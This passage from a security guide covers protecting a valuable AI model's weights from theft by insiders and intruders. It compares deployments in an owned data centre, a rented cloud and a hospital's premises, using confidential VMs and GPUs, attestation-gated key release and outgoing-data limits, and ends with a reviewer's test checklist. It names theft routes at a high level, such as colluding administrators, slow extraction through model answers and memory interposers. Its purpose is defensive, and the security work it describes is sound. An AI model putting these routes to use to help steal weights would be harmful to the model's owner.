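The TEE is worth its cost for a model like this because, with it, one stolen password is usually not enough to take the weights. Leaving it out would save about four servers in every hundred on eight B200s. But one administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, could then copy the whole model from memory, even if the building is guarded and the administrators are employees. The outgoing limit would slow the theft, unless the same person also manages the device that enforces it or can carry out a disk.

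Several insiders working together could still steal the weights, particularly if they control the key policy and the network device. A flaw in the worker could also let a thief extract them slowly through the answers. Neither attack requires breaking the TEE, so Alice should spend the next part of her budget on vetting staff and auditing the worker.

### A rented cloud

Whether Alice can safely rent depends on which parts of the provider she distrusts. Lee and colleagues divide the provider into the company, its employees, and hackers who have broken in. They exclude the company as an attacker because a large provider that stole from customers would risk catastrophic damage to its business. They treat employees and hackers as serious threats. Thousands of developers and administrators may have remote access, though only a small workforce can touch the machines. Two of the four researchers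 work for Microsoft, which sells cloud services, but their argument for excluding the company is reasonable for commercial theft, though weaker for access compelled by a court order.

If Alice accepts this division, she should rent a whole eight-GPU machine from a large provider, so that no other tenants share it, and run the same sandbox, confidential VM and GPU mode as in her own data centre. She keeps the key service on her own premises and checks the manufacturers' signatures herself. Her policy rejects AMD's Milan processors and, where the provider offers the evidence, requires proof that the machine is in the provider's data centre. The outgoing limit is harder to arrange. She can send all traffic through a separate machine she controls, but she has to rely on the provider's network settings to block other routes.

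The nearest alternative is an ordinary virtual machine on a host without administrator access, such as AWS Nitro. It's simpler, loses no throughput to encryption, and addresses much the same threat from individual employees. Alice rejects it because she would have to trust the provider's claims about what runs on the host, whereas with attestation she can at least refuse the key to a machine that fails her checks. If she can't get confidential GPUs, Nitro is a reasonable second choice for a model of moderate value.

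Several risks remain. The provider may be slow to fix a flaw like Mior, and parts of the boot firmware may be closed to inspection. A technician with an interposer could read the machine's memory, and so could the provider under legal pressure. If a foreign government would want the model badly enough to apply that pressure, Alice shouldn't put it in a cloud within that government's reach.

### A customer's premises

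A hospital asks Alice to install the model in the hospital's server room because patient records must not leave the building. The hospital would then control the host machine, physical access to it and the network. Anyone who bribed the staff or broke in would have the same control.

Alice could send the hospital a sealed server with a confidential VM, confidential GPUs and a registered processor. She should refuse to send her best model this way, because nothing would stop an attacker with physical access and enough time. The limit on outgoing data doesn't help either, because the hospital owns the network and a thief could carry the data out on a disk.

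Alice can offer to run the model in her own data centre and protect the hospital's records there. Edgeless Systems and Erebor address this problem. The hospital's software would check the attestation report before sending anything, and the sandbox would keep the model server from leaking the records to Alice's staff. The weights stay in a building she controls, but the hospital has to trust that building, because the physical attacks that worry Alice at the hospital would also work there. Some hospitals won't accept this arrangement, and the law may not allow it.

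In that case, Alice can install a smaller model that she could accept losing. A confidential VM and a contract would still deter casual copying, but she should choose the model and set its price as if the customer will eventually have a copy. The main risk is that she misjudges what the smaller model is worth, or that it reveals techniques she also uses in the larger one.

### A checklist for reviewers

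With the operator's written permission, a reviewer should test a separate machine that has the same settings as the real one but holds dummy weights and a test key. Each test needs a comparison that should succeed. For example, if the key service refuses an altered image, it may be offline, so the reviewer first has to see it accept the correct one.

Key release deserves the most tests, because one mistake there hands over the whole model. Starting from a setup that works, the reviewer changes one thing at a time. The service should refuse the key in all of these cases:

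- One byte of the loader is different.
- The image is correct, but the virtual machine is in debug mode.
- The report is genuine but answers an earlier random number.
- The image was once on the approved list, and Alice has since removed it.
- The firmware is older than the policy's minimum.
- One of the eight GPUs is not in confidential mode.
- A server that has finished loading asks for the key again.

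The reviewer should also look in the service's log for the reason for each refusal. If the reason is wrong, such as a network timeout in the debug-mode case, the test hasn't checked the rule.

The next table covers the other boundaries.

| Boundary | Evidence to request | Safe test | Sign that the protection is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the server | The running configuration, the engine's version and the list of shared folders | From inside, try to open a test file outside the sandbox, contact a test address and request an attestation report. All three should fail. | The container runs in privileged mode, or a program supposedly in gVisor sees the real kernel's version number. |
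| Host and guest memory | A fresh attestation report, checked with the manufacturer's certificates | Put a marker text in the guest's private memory and have the administrator search a memory dump for it. The same search should find it in an ordinary virtual machine. | The marker appears in the dump, or the operator can offer only a log entry as proof. |
| GPU memory | Attestation reports from all GPUs, with driver and firmware versions | Turn on the developer tools on one test GPU. Its attestation should fail. | Performance counters, MPS or GPUDirect RDMA work normally. |
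| GPU's access to main memory | The host's IOMMU settings and device groups | Restart the test host and confirm from its start-up log that the IOMMU is on. | The log doesn't mention an active IOMMU, or two tenants' devices share a group. |
| Outgoing data | The limit, the device that enforces it and a list of all routes out | Send 10 MB of random data by each route. At 160 kbit/s, this should take over eight minutes. | The data arrives sooner, or one route has no limit. |
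| Key policy | The list of people who can change it, and the log of past changes | Have one administrator try to approve a test image alone. The service should refuse. | One account can make the change, or backups of the key are outside the service. |
| Building | Visitor records, maintenance records and the processors' registered identifiers | Compare the identifiers in the attestation reports with the machines in the room. | An identifier is missing from the register, or a server was open with only one person present. |

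On B200s, loading speed is another clue to whether encryption is on. Asad and Grunseid measured about 50 GB per second in normal mode, so if a supposedly confidential server copies weights to a GPU at close to that speed, the encryption is probably off. This clue will stop working once servers use the direct encrypted link between processor and GPU, which should be much faster.

The reviewer should repeat the tests after every change to the image, the driver or the firmware, because an update can restore a default setting. The Security Level 5 draft also calls for regular tests of whether data can leave the network.

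A cloud provider will probably not let a customer dump a host's memory or inspect its IOMMU. The reviewer can still run all the key-release tests and the tests inside the virtual machine. For protections the reviewer can't test, the report should name the document in which the provider claims them and record that nobody outside the provider has tested them.
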